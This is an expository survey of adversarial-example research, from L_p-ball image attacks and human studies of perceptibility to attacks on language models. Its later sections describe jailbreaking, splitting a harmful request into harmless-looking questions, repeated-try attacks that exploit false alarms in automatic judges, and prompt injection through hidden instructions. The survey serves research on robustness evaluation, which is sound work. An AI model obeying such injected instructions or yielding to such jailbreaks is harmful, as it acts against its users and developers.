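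- On ImageNet, labels probably hold for most pictures at 4/255. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, even the best attack needed an L_2 size of about 9 before people chose its intended category 10% of the time.

Researchers already adjust the radius in some cases. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, uses 3/255 for the greyscale images in the TissueMNIST dataset, partly to avoid changing their true labels. It keeps the usual 8/255 for its other datasets, including CIFAR-10.

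Keeping changes invisible requires an even smaller radius. In the human trials in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people detected most altered pictures at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. So at 8/255, most CIFAR-10 pictures keep their content, but people can usually tell that they have been altered.

Shrinking the ball also excludes harmless changes. With the radius cut to 0.1, a model could misread Goodfellow's noisy but readable 4 and still get a perfect robustness score. Sharif and colleagues note that a smaller radius may exclude attacks that fool models but not people, which are the ones researchers set out to study.

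A single radius also has to be small enough for the image whose content is easiest to change. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, and covering a small object in a photograph takes only a small L_2 change. A separate radius for each image would exclude fewer content-preserving changes, but someone would have to find out where each label changes. Sharif and colleagues point out that this may require human judgement for every image, which the L_p ball was meant to avoid.

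A smaller radius may not fully restore a model's sensitivity to real changes either. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST models at radii from 0 to 0.4 and tested them on digits altered so that their label changed. Models trained at larger radii agreed with people less often, and even those trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended model. The altered digits differed from the originals by 0.3 or more, so training at such small radii did not require the models to get them wrong. This result comes from one simple dataset. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave a model's answer the same, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps with them.

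## Can content preservation be measured?

Tests inside the L_p ball need no human judges, because each attacked image takes the label of its original. To test content-preserving attacks, researchers have to find out what each new image shows. Several groups have tried, but some asked people what an image shows, while others asked whether someone had altered it.

### Birds, bicycles and the right to abstain

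Brown and colleagues designed their contest so that nobody would have to define content in advance. Models must tell birds from bicycles, and attackers can study each model's code and weights before submitting a picture. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) suggests using new photographs, 3D renderings, edited composites and the output of image generators. A model may abstain, but one confident mistake on a picture that all the judges accept breaks the defence.

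The organisers chose this task because people find it easy and ordinary models can get every normal test picture right. They also wanted a task that nobody could solve with hand-written rules.

Half the prize money would go to the first defence to survive 90 days with a bounty on it, and the other half to attackers. Each week the organisers would publish the new attacks, and any later defence would have to withstand them all. A team could submit only ten pictures a day, since people would have to check each one. Defenders could appeal to a review board if they thought a picture was ambiguous. Before paying the main prize, the board would re-examine every picture the judges had rejected.

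This procedure can establish that a model has failed, but it can't rank models. A model loses as soon as somebody finds an error, whether it errs on one picture in a billion or on half of them. A defence might also last 90 days because few skilled people attacked it.

To stop a model from abstaining on everything, Brown and colleagues require it to answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, and to get those answers right. It may abstain on any other picture, including every attacked one, so a defender could build a model that answers only when a picture looks like a typical photograph from the dataset. Keeping the set private makes it hard to memorise, but someone who submits many defences could gradually learn what is in it, so the organisers reserve the right to run extra tests.

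Whether allowing models to abstain is too lenient depends on what happens when they do. Brown and colleagues have in mind a home assistant that can ask its owner when it is unsure who should receive a message, but a car approaching a red-tinted truck has to act immediately. Suppose a model classifies 80% of ordinary photographs correctly and abstains on every recoloured one. It never makes a confident mistake, so it could win the contest, yet its robust accuracy against recolouring is zero. The organisers could expose this by also publishing the share of valid attack pictures each model classifies correctly.

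### A perfect score on fixed attacks

The contest was to open once somebody had beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up: L_infinity noise on 1,000 images, rotations and shifts of 1,000 images, and L_2 noise on 100 images. Google Brain, the research group most of the organisers belonged to, published the scores as accuracies at 80% coverage, which means a model could abstain on a fifth of the images.

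| Model | Unaltered | Rotation and shift | L_infinity noise | L_2 noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on ImageNet | 100.0% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Ordinary network trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, December 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Brown and colleagues had warned that a good warm-up score might mean little. They wrote a simple defence that adds random noise to the picture and rounds the model's output to 0 or 1. It completely stops both noise attacks without making the model any more robust. The L_2 attack moves along the boundary between the two labels, and the random noise keeps shifting that boundary. The L_infinity attack estimates a gradient from small changes in the output, which rounding removes. The defence fails against the rotation attack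 because it tries every setting. There is no sign that the perfect entry relied on such tricks, but beating three known attacks is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who may submit anything.

After that entry arrived, Google Brain announced on the project's page that it was verifying the result and preparing to launch the full contest. The page has no results from an open contest and no explanation for the delay, so the contest seems never to have opened, which leaves the 90-day rule untested.

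### The 2021 ImageNet competition

Alibaba's security division and Tsinghua University did organise a larger competition for CVPR, a computer vision conference, and this time only attackers competed. It drew 1,559 teams and offered $100,000 in prizes, according to Alibaba Security's *CVPR-2021 AIC Phase VI Track2* (2021). *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports that only around a hundred teams submitted anything.

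The first two stages used automatic scoring, with 5,000 pictures in each. The score multiplied three numbers between 0 and 1, then multiplied the result by 100:

- the attack success rate
- a naturalness score based on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's features over two whole sets of pictures
- a similarity score based on LPIPS, the learned perceptual distance used in perceptual adversarial training

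For example, an FID of 50 gives a naturalness score of 0.87, and an LPIPS distance of 0.3 gives a similarity score of 0.89. With a success rate of 80%, the total score is 100 × 0.8 × 0.87 × 0.89, or about 62. The organisers included LPIPS to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures that were already known to fool models. But an LPIPS distance of 0.7 or more reduces the total score to zero, even if the picture still shows the same object.

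In the final stage, people compared each successful attack with its original. Five annotators voted on whether the meaning had changed, and the picture scored zero if a majority said it had. Five also rated its quality on a five-level scale, and if the meaning was kept, the score was the average rating divided by 5. The winning team scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000 points for 5,000 pictures.

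Human judges changed the order of the teams. Among the final top five, a team called GoodAdv had the fourth-best automatic score in the second stage but finished second. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the good visual quality of its pictures. The winners' own calculation doesn't fit that explanation. They put the average quality of their successful pictures at 2.85 out of 5 and GoodAdv's at 2.3, counting pictures whose meaning had changed as zero.

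The winning attack was an L_p attack. Liu and colleagues, whose method of adjusting feature maps appeared earlier, entered a different version that adds pixel noise within an L_infinity limit. It tries limits from 4/255 to 64/255 and stops at the first one where a second group of models gives the true label less than 1% probability. The scoring favoured this approach because the highest quality level was for pictures that looked basically the same as the original, so an obvious recolouring could lose points even if it kept the picture's meaning. The final score therefore rewarded both preserving content and staying close to the original, without separating the two.

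### 346 people look for altered pictures

Fazlija and colleagues ran the most careful human study of these attacks. Their testing procedure, SCOOTER, measures whether people notice that a picture has been altered. They tested three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks described earlier, with a separate group of 50 to 74 people for each attack.

The target was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L_infinity changes of 4/255, so an attack usually had to go beyond the standard ball to fool it. The researchers chose 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly. Each showed only one kind of ImageNet object and had no watermark, filter or other obvious edit.

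Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 successful attacks, one at a time and in random order, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more pictures served as attention checks. In all, 346 people gave 34,600 ratings.

| Attack | Success rate | Average rating, attacked | Average rating, real | Gap |
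|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

AdvPP, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik's attack based on sampling from a probability distribution, was the least noticeable of the six attacks but rarely fooled the model. Natural Color Fool fooled the model almost every time, but people nearly always spotted it.

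To count as unnoticed, an attack had to pass an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that two averages are equal and looks for evidence that they differ. If it finds none, the averages may be equal, or the study may have been too small. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the averages differ by more than a stated margin, here 0.2 points. The researchers must reject two claims at the 5% level:

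1. People rate attacked pictures as more real than untouched ones by over 0.2.
2. People rate untouched pictures as more real than attacked ones by over 0.2.

Suppose the measured gap is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.03. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.15, which is inside the 0.2 margin, so the attack passes. With fewer raters, the standard error might be 0.1, and the interval would run from −0.06 to 0.26. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, but the attack would still fail the equivalence test because the true gap could be above 0.2.

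All six attacks failed the equivalence test. For Natural Color Fool, the researchers could easily reject the first claim (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴) but not the second (p = 1.000). They couldn't reject the second claim for AdvPP either (p = 1.000). Failing the test doesn't by itself prove that people noticed the changes, but a p-value this close to 1 means that the gap is far beyond the margin.

The choice of margin made no difference here, because all six would have failed even with a margin of 1.0, five times the 0.2 that Fazlija and colleagues used. They took 0.2 from simulations of how much the average rating of untouched photographs varies from one group of 50 people to another, which may have little to do with how much suspicion an attacker can tolerate.

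A seventh attack, the feature-map version of Liu and colleagues' method, also failed. It prepares its pictures without access to the target model. Its gap of 1.01 was slightly smaller than AdvPP's, but it fooled the robust model on only 3.6% of the photographs.

Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from these numbers. First, participants knew to look for altered pictures, and half the pictures they saw were altered. People scrolling through a website would probably notice less. Second, the robust model may have forced the attacks to make larger changes than an ordinary model would. Fazlija and colleagues say that some of the colour changes were stronger than in the attacks' original papers, although those papers may have printed their best examples.

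Third, a rating depends on the other pictures in the batch. The groups that saw AdvPP and ACA rated untouched photographs lower than the other groups did and took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19, presumably because the attacks were harder to spot. The gap between the ratings of untouched and attacked photographs is therefore a better measure than the attack's rating alone. For example, the hue and saturation shift got a higher rating than ACA, but ACA had the smaller gap.

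### Cheaper judges

A SCOOTER study of one attack costs about £215, or $293, so Fazlija and colleagues checked whether software could replace the human participants. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images, much the same instructions and rating scale. They also ranked the six attacks on eight standard image metrics, awarding 5 points for first place on each metric and none for last, for a maximum total of 40.

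| Attack | Gap, people | Gap, GPT-4o | Points from image metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 1.31 | 17 |
| ACA | 1.87 | 2.44 | 11 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 1.98 | 2.71 | 21 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 3.32 | 21 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 3.22 | 19 |
| Natural Color Fool | 2.72 | 3.31 | 31 |

Natural Color Fool ranked first on the image metrics, though people found it the easiest attack to spot, and the two attacks people found hardest to spot ranked last. A flaw in the comparison may partly explain this. One of the eight metrics is related to FID, which tends to be worse when computed from fewer pictures, and the comparison used about 2,700 successful pictures from Natural Color Fool but only 241 from AdvPP.

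Metrics that compare each picture with its own original don't have this problem, but they also did poorly. Of the 15 tested, TOPIQ agreed best with human ratings overall. Its correlation with them was 0.46 for the hue and saturation shift, but below 0.3 for every other attack and close to zero for cAdv. None of the 15, which included LPIPS, tracked human ratings reliably across attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues found a high correlation for LPIPS, but this doesn't contradict these results because they compared averages for groups of pictures.

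GPT-4o did better. Its gaps ranked the attacks in almost the same order as people's did, and rating either all 2,966 untouched photographs or a full set of attacked ones costs about $4.90. It was less reliable on single pictures when the attack was subtle, giving a negative rating to 94.7% of Natural Color Fool's pictures but only 29.5% of AdvPP's. Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o as a first screen. Newer models may be better judges, but the circularity objection applies to any AI judge, since an attack may fool both the judge and the classifier.

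### Noticing a change and losing the content

Fazlija and colleagues didn't ask anyone what the pictures showed. Their own definition of an unrestricted adversarial example also requires people to give the attacked picture its original label, and the ratings can't establish that. What the study implies therefore depends on which definition of an attack we use:

| Definition | What the ratings imply for the six attacks |
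|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | All fail, since people spotted the changes without even seeing the originals |
| Non-suspicious input | All fail if someone is checking for altered pictures |
| Same label and unnoticed | All fail, whatever the labels |
| Song and colleagues | Unclear: many pictures may not look realistic, and nobody voted on labels |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Nothing |
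| Content-constrained input | Nothing |
| Brown and colleagues | Nothing |

These verdicts are about each attack's average output, and single pictures may do better.

Critics of the L_p ball who care only about content could still count Natural Color Fool's 92.2% as a real success, though the true figure might be much lower because some of the recoloured objects may be hard to recognise. ACA's success is more doubtful. Fazlija and colleagues describe its output as new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object in an abstract form. Some people might no longer give such a picture its original label, in which case the model's changed prediction isn't clearly an error.

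### Asking whether the meaning survived

In August 2026, Braun and colleagues asked about content directly in a study of homework pictures altered to mislead AI assistants. They used 300 multiple-choice questions with pictures. The attack changed each pixel value by up to 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet limit, and steered the assistants towards a randomly chosen wrong answer.

Three annotators compared every original with its altered version, without knowing which was which, and judged whether both pictures had the same content for answering the question. Of the 900 judgements, 92.8% were "same", 5.2% "unsure" and 2.1% "different". Excluding the unsure ones, 97.8% were "same". The pictures had still changed a good deal, averaging only 0.58 on a standard measure of structural similarity on which identical pictures score 1.

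The second check was an equivalence test, and this one passed. Five researchers with teaching experience estimated how many students would choose each answer. For each question, a researcher saw only the original picture or only the altered one. The altered pictures raised the estimated share of students choosing the planted wrong answer by 2.75 percentage points (90% confidence interval 1.58 to 3.92). The whole interval is inside the 5-point margin that Braun and colleagues had set in advance, though a teacher might reasonably want a stricter one. The interval also excludes zero, so the alterations did seem to make the questions slightly more misleading. These figures are the researchers' estimates rather than students' actual answers.

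A larger problem is that the annotators judged all 300 pictures, while the attack worked on few of them. Among questions that an assistant had answered correctly before the attack, the assistant gave the planted answer to an average of 8.2% in one set of questions, 3.6% in another and 1.9% in the third. The share of judgements that were "unsure" or "different" was about as small, so the attack could in principle have worked mainly on the pictures whose content it had damaged.

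The pattern of errors partly rules out damage to the pictures as the explanation. In the set where the attack worked best, 94% of the assistants' new errors were the planted answer. If damage alone had caused the errors, they would have been spread over all three wrong answers, and about a third would have matched the planted one by chance. In the second set only 37% matched, so damage could explain many of those errors.

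Braun and colleagues can use an attack that often fails because they select the questions on which it works. They query each assistant 30 times per question, keep the questions on which it reliably gives the planted answer, and combine 20 of them into one assignment. By their calculation, the assignment catches at least 95% of students who copy everything from one of three assistants, and wrongly flags fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students. The second figure relies on the teachers' estimates. If up to half of honest students might choose each planted answer, the bound rises to about 2 in 100. Content preservation matters for each of the 20 selected questions, since a single damaged picture could count against an honest student.

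### What a sound protocol would need

These studies suggest that researchers should first state the task, the content the attack must preserve and how long people may look, and then ask people who haven't seen the original what the altered picture shows. Annotators who see both versions, as in the 2021 competition and the homework study, may recognise an object in the altered picture only because they know from the original what to look for. If it also matters whether the change goes unnoticed, a separate group should judge that, because people hunting for edits may look at the content differently.

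Human judges should see a random sample of the pictures that fooled the model, mixed with unaltered ones. People mislabel some ordinary photographs, and without the unaltered pictures we can't tell those mistakes from the effect of the attack. The main result should be the share of all attacked pictures that both fool the model and keep their content. If an attack fools the model on 92% of pictures and people still recognise the content in three quarters of those, that share is 69%.

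An equivalence test can then show whether the attack as a whole preserves content. Suppose people correctly label 95% of untouched pictures and 94% of attacked ones, and the researchers decided in advance to accept a drop of up to 3 points. With 1,000 different pictures of each kind and one answer per picture, the drop is at most about 2.7 points with 95% confidence, so the attack passes. With 100 of each, the upper bound rises to about 6.3 points, so the attack fails because the sample is too small.

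The protocol also needs a rule about how often defences may abstain. The 80% requirement in the bird-or-bicycle contest covers only ordinary pictures. Organisers could set a similar minimum for attacked pictures whose content the judges have confirmed. They could also reuse those pictures to test later models without new judgements, although a fixed collection can't replace attacks designed against each new model.

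Human judges are affordable for evaluating finished models but too expensive for adversarial training. At SCOOTER's rate of about 4p per rating, five judgements on each of 10,000 test images would cost roughly £2,150 for each attack on each model. Adversarial training that goes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images 100 times produces five million attacked images, and judging each one once would cost about £215,000. Training therefore still has to rely on an automatic stand-in for content, such as an L_p ball, a range of angles or a learned distance.

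## What attacks on language models show

Researchers who attack language models, programs that classify or write text, have had to work without the L_p ball, because a word can't change by a small amount such as 8/255 the way a pixel can. They first required edits to keep the meaning of the text, and later dropped almost every limit on what the attacker may write. Text is therefore the best evidence we have about what happens when researchers abandon the L_p ball, as critics want them to do for images.

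### No small ball for words

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) say in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that text has no clear counterpart to an indistinguishable change, because anyone who compares two different sentences can see that they differ. Researchers can count edited letters, but that is a poor guide to meaning. Changing one letter turns "the defendant is not guilty" into "the defendant is now guilty", and a faithful paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original.

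A language model converts each word into a vector, or list of numbers, and a researcher can define a ball around that vector. But almost all points in the ball match no word, so an attacker who can only type can't use those points.

The first common replacement was the synonym attack. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) searched for word swaps that made a classifier err, for example about whether a film review was positive. They reported that people still classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. TextFooler, a 2019 attack, searched faster and succeeded more often.

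Morris and colleagues adapted Gilmer and colleagues' categories to text and described four limits that an attack may have to respect:

- the meaning stays the same
- the edit adds no grammatical errors
- few characters change
- readers don't suspect that anyone has altered the text

Which of these requirements apply depends on the attacker. People who download a pirated PDF, like viewers of a pirated boxing match, don't mind an obvious edit, so the attacker only has to preserve the meaning. Preserving the meaning doesn't always preserve the correct label. If the task is to tell modern from older English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

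### Checking the synonym attacks

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the edits made by TextFooler and the 2018 attack preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Earlier studies had often asked how similar the two texts were, but two sentences can seem similar even when they differ by one crucial word. Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the 2018 attack 2.70. In all, 38% of the edits introduced grammatical errors. People told altered sentences from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

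One edit changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". TextFooler counted this as a success because the classifier switched from positive to negative, but many readers would also have judged the edited text negative.

The researchers then attacked BERT, a language model from 2018, using TextFooler's search with tighter limits. Both versions measure how close two words are by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The vectors (3, 4) and (1, 0) have a similarity of 0.6, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96. TextFooler accepted word swaps with a similarity above 0.5. The new version required 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and it required sentences to pass a grammar checker.

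| Texts | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Success rate, before | Success rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

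The drop of more than 70 points probably overstates how many of the original successes were invalid. Vector similarity only approximates meaning, so a threshold of 0.9 may reject good synonyms along with bad ones. This threshold caused most of the drop, since removing it alone brought success rates back up to between 52.9% and 87.1%. A low success rate is also weak evidence of robustness to full paraphrases, because a word-by-word attack doesn't generate them.

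Morris and colleagues also ran both search methods under identical limits. The 2018 search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's (95.0% against 91.1% under loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under strict ones), but it needed over 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from looser limits. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a separate evaluation, also found that most attacks fooled their targets but often produced unnatural language and failed to preserve the original label.

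Defenders of the L_p ball can fairly say that researchers who promise to preserve meaning will overstate their success unless someone checks. But the similarity thresholds are also exact limits, and anyone could compare the two attacks once both had to respect them. However, adding altered texts from either TextFooler or its stricter version to BERT's training data produced no significant change in robustness.

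### An injury filter with human attackers

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) also did not require attacks to begin from a given text. Working at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, they wanted a system that would never make one particular kind of mistake, whatever the input. They contrasted this goal with robustness within an L_p ball, which is the aim of most adversarial training for images.

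The system reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not introduce a physical injury to any character. One model proposes sentences and a second, the classifier, blocks those it classifies as introducing an injury. A failure is a sentence that introduces an injury but gets past the classifier. The researchers chose injuries because ordinary people can recognise them, so human judges could supply the labels.

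After training the classifier on fan fiction, the team attacked it and retrained it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe, which added 1,492 training examples.
2. Another language model paraphrased those passages, adding 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, adding 4,904.

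The main measure of robustness was how long a contractor needed to find one failure.

| Contractor's method | Before the three rounds | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The attacks made no visible difference on ordinary passages, where each of the four versions of the classifier missed 2 or 3 of 2,447 injurious passages. These low numbers depended on a very strict threshold, which blocked any sentence with an estimated injury probability above roughly 0.2%. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but the system could keep proposing sentences until one passed, so raters found the final output almost as good as unfiltered text.

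The first classifier looked nearly perfect on ordinary passages, yet a contractor could make it fail in 20 minutes. This supports the critics, because unrestricted attackers found weaknesses that a large random test missed. Time to failure is also a usable measure of robustness that doesn't require defining an L_p ball.

It also depends on who is attacking. The contractors' later examples tended to be borderline, such as a father smiling in the afterlife, which only implies that he has died. Researchers on the team used the same tool with different tactics and found examples with much clearer injuries.

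The team later judged that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. One member needed about 40 minutes to write a passage with an explicit violent death that the final classifier scored at 0.10%, below the threshold. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, the classifier labelled over 99% of held-out passages written with the tool as harmless, although most contained injuries. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising signs that a passage had been written with the tool. But they didn't think the project proved that the approach fails, because they had used small models, retrained too rarely, and given contractors an incentive to write borderline cases.

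### Prompts with no limit on form

Most recent work studies chatbots and similar systems, which write open-ended replies. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making explosives. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026), first released in February 2025 under a different title, Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that problems like jailbreaking are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the L_p problem was.

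The limits on changing the input disappeared because attacks on language models don't have to preserve a true label, as attacks on images do. A language model should never give out instructions for explosives, whatever the prompt looks like, so nothing in the prompt has to stay the same. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the prompt is an unconstrained input, or a content-constrained one if the attacker needs an answer to a particular question. Someone still has to judge whether the reply is harmful, but not whether the prompt has kept its meaning.

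| | Image classifier, L_p ball | Language model, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A wrong label | A "harmful" reply, which has no formal definition |
| What the attacker may do | Change each pixel value by up to epsilon | Write anything, and in some studies retrain the model |
| Who finds the strongest attacks | A gradient search | Often skilled people |
| Who scores the result | A program that compares two labels | People, or another language model |
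| Can others repeat the test? | Usually | Often not, because companies update models without notice |

Rando and colleagues call robustness within an L_p ball necessary but not sufficient, and say that it remains largely unsolved after a decade. They worry that researchers who can't make progress on this precise problem have little hope with a vaguer one. Two of the four, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also did some of the work on unrestricted and multi-norm attacks described earlier, so the group includes people who have worked on more than the standard L_p problem.

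Rando and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that researchers have finally turned to the right problem, which was always difficult. They accept that this may be so, and note that researchers could have defined toy problems for text, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, but mostly chose not to. Another objection is that "never produce this" is a simpler goal than "label everything correctly". They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so even "this" is hard to define. A third is that newer models are harder to attack. They answer that this may be true on average, but most models still fail against a determined attacker.

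They recommend, much as Gilmer and colleagues did to image researchers in 2018, that a paper state whether it studies a real security problem or aims at scientific understanding. They accept a vague definition of harm in security work if the danger is clear, but they want work aimed at scientific understanding to use formal sub-problems like the L_p ball.

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view from the history of failed image defences. They blame those failures on researchers pursuing better scores without rigorous, standardised tests, and argue that research on language models needs simpler, measurable and reproducible goals.

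### When the judge is wrong

Members of the same group later tested how well automatic judges score jailbreaks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues collected replies from four language models under five kinds of attack. One automatic judge, itself a language model, first picked out the replies it considered harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these, and rated only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its counts and its description of the ratings fit this reading.)

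Four other judges then classified 2,746 of these replies, half of which people had labeled harmful, and on average did only slightly better than chance. The set left out every reply the first judge had labeled safe. Many of those were probably easy cases, so the judges might score higher on all replies. But published success rates count the replies that a judge flags, so errors on those replies affect the rates directly.

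False alarms favour attacks that try many times. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. An attacker who collects 10,000 harmless replies will almost certainly have at least one flagged, and the usual scoring rule counts that as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives a correction:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × share of flagged replies that are really harmful

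If an attack has a reported success rate of 90% and people confirm that 22% of its flagged replies are harmful, the corrected rate is about 20%. In one of the paper's comparisons, an attack that relies on repeated tries, up to 10,000 per request, had the highest reported rate and the lowest corrected rate. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request. If each reply had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, a set of ten would include at least one harmful reply about 92% of the time.

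Adding more judges doesn't reliably help. On some requests the panel was almost unanimous and still disagreed with people. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) studied different attacks, aimed at the judge itself, and found that committees cut their success rate from 73.8% to 19.3%. The theorem usually cited for committees assumes that the members err independently and are right more than half the time, and the panel's judges came close to violating both conditions.

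The human labels are also limited because labellers rated whether the model was willing to comply, so a reply with useless instructions could still count as harmful. That is the wrong criterion for someone worried about actual weapons. Rando and colleagues point out that non-experts often can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Two research groups could therefore both use careful human judges and still measure different things, as happened with images, where some studies asked about content and others about signs of editing.

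### Realism and comparability

By 2026 there was plenty of evidence that jailbreak scores are hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. For example, an attack that works on 2% of independent tries succeeds 2% of the time if researchers allow one try, and 87% if they allow a hundred and count any success. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes accounting for the attacker's computing effort, which would at least make this difference visible.

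Defences have also fared badly. MATS, a research training programme, lists a study in which stronger attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences tested, although the designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), testing before release still regularly misses failures.

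Stronger attacks also broke most early L_p defences, even though those were tested under clear rules, so dropping the L_p bound does not explain all of these problems. Image researchers, however, could agree that a defence had failed, and their best score on one fixed test rose from 44% in 2018 to nearly 74%. There is no comparable record for jailbreaks, so it is hard to tell whether newer models are more robust or have only faced weaker attacks.

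Some researchers have tried to give text a limit like epsilon. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) caps a prompt's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its words are, estimated from how often short word sequences occur in ordinary text. If four successive words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4. A string of unrelated words might score in the thousands. The same limit applies to every attack, and the paper found that some attacks that normally produce gibberish could be adapted to meet it. But perplexity has the same weakness as the L_p norm, since a fluent prompt can be dangerous and a strange-looking one harmless.

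Proofs of robustness still require some limit on how an attacker can change the input. Maloyan proves that if a system's decision stays the same under small input changes with an average probability of 95%, attacks limited to such changes can succeed at most 5% of the time. For all other attacks, Maloyan's thesis provides only a model fitted to experiments.

With the shift to language models, attackers became free to submit anything, and whether an attack succeeded became a matter of opinion. But success can be checked objectively even when attackers are unrestricted. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while carrying out a task, to make it do something its user didn't ask for, such as sending an email. The attacker may write anything, yet a program can check whether the email was sent. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some tests already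 work this way, though realistic ones are expensive to build. After the injury project, Ziegler's team also turned to simple tasks that a computer can check, and kept the attackers unrestricted.

Such tests restore much of the comparability that jailbreak research lost, at least if everyone attacks the same version of a model with a stated budget. They work only where a program can recognise the harm. A program can check whether a model sent an email to the wrong address, but not whether its advice would help someone build a weapon.
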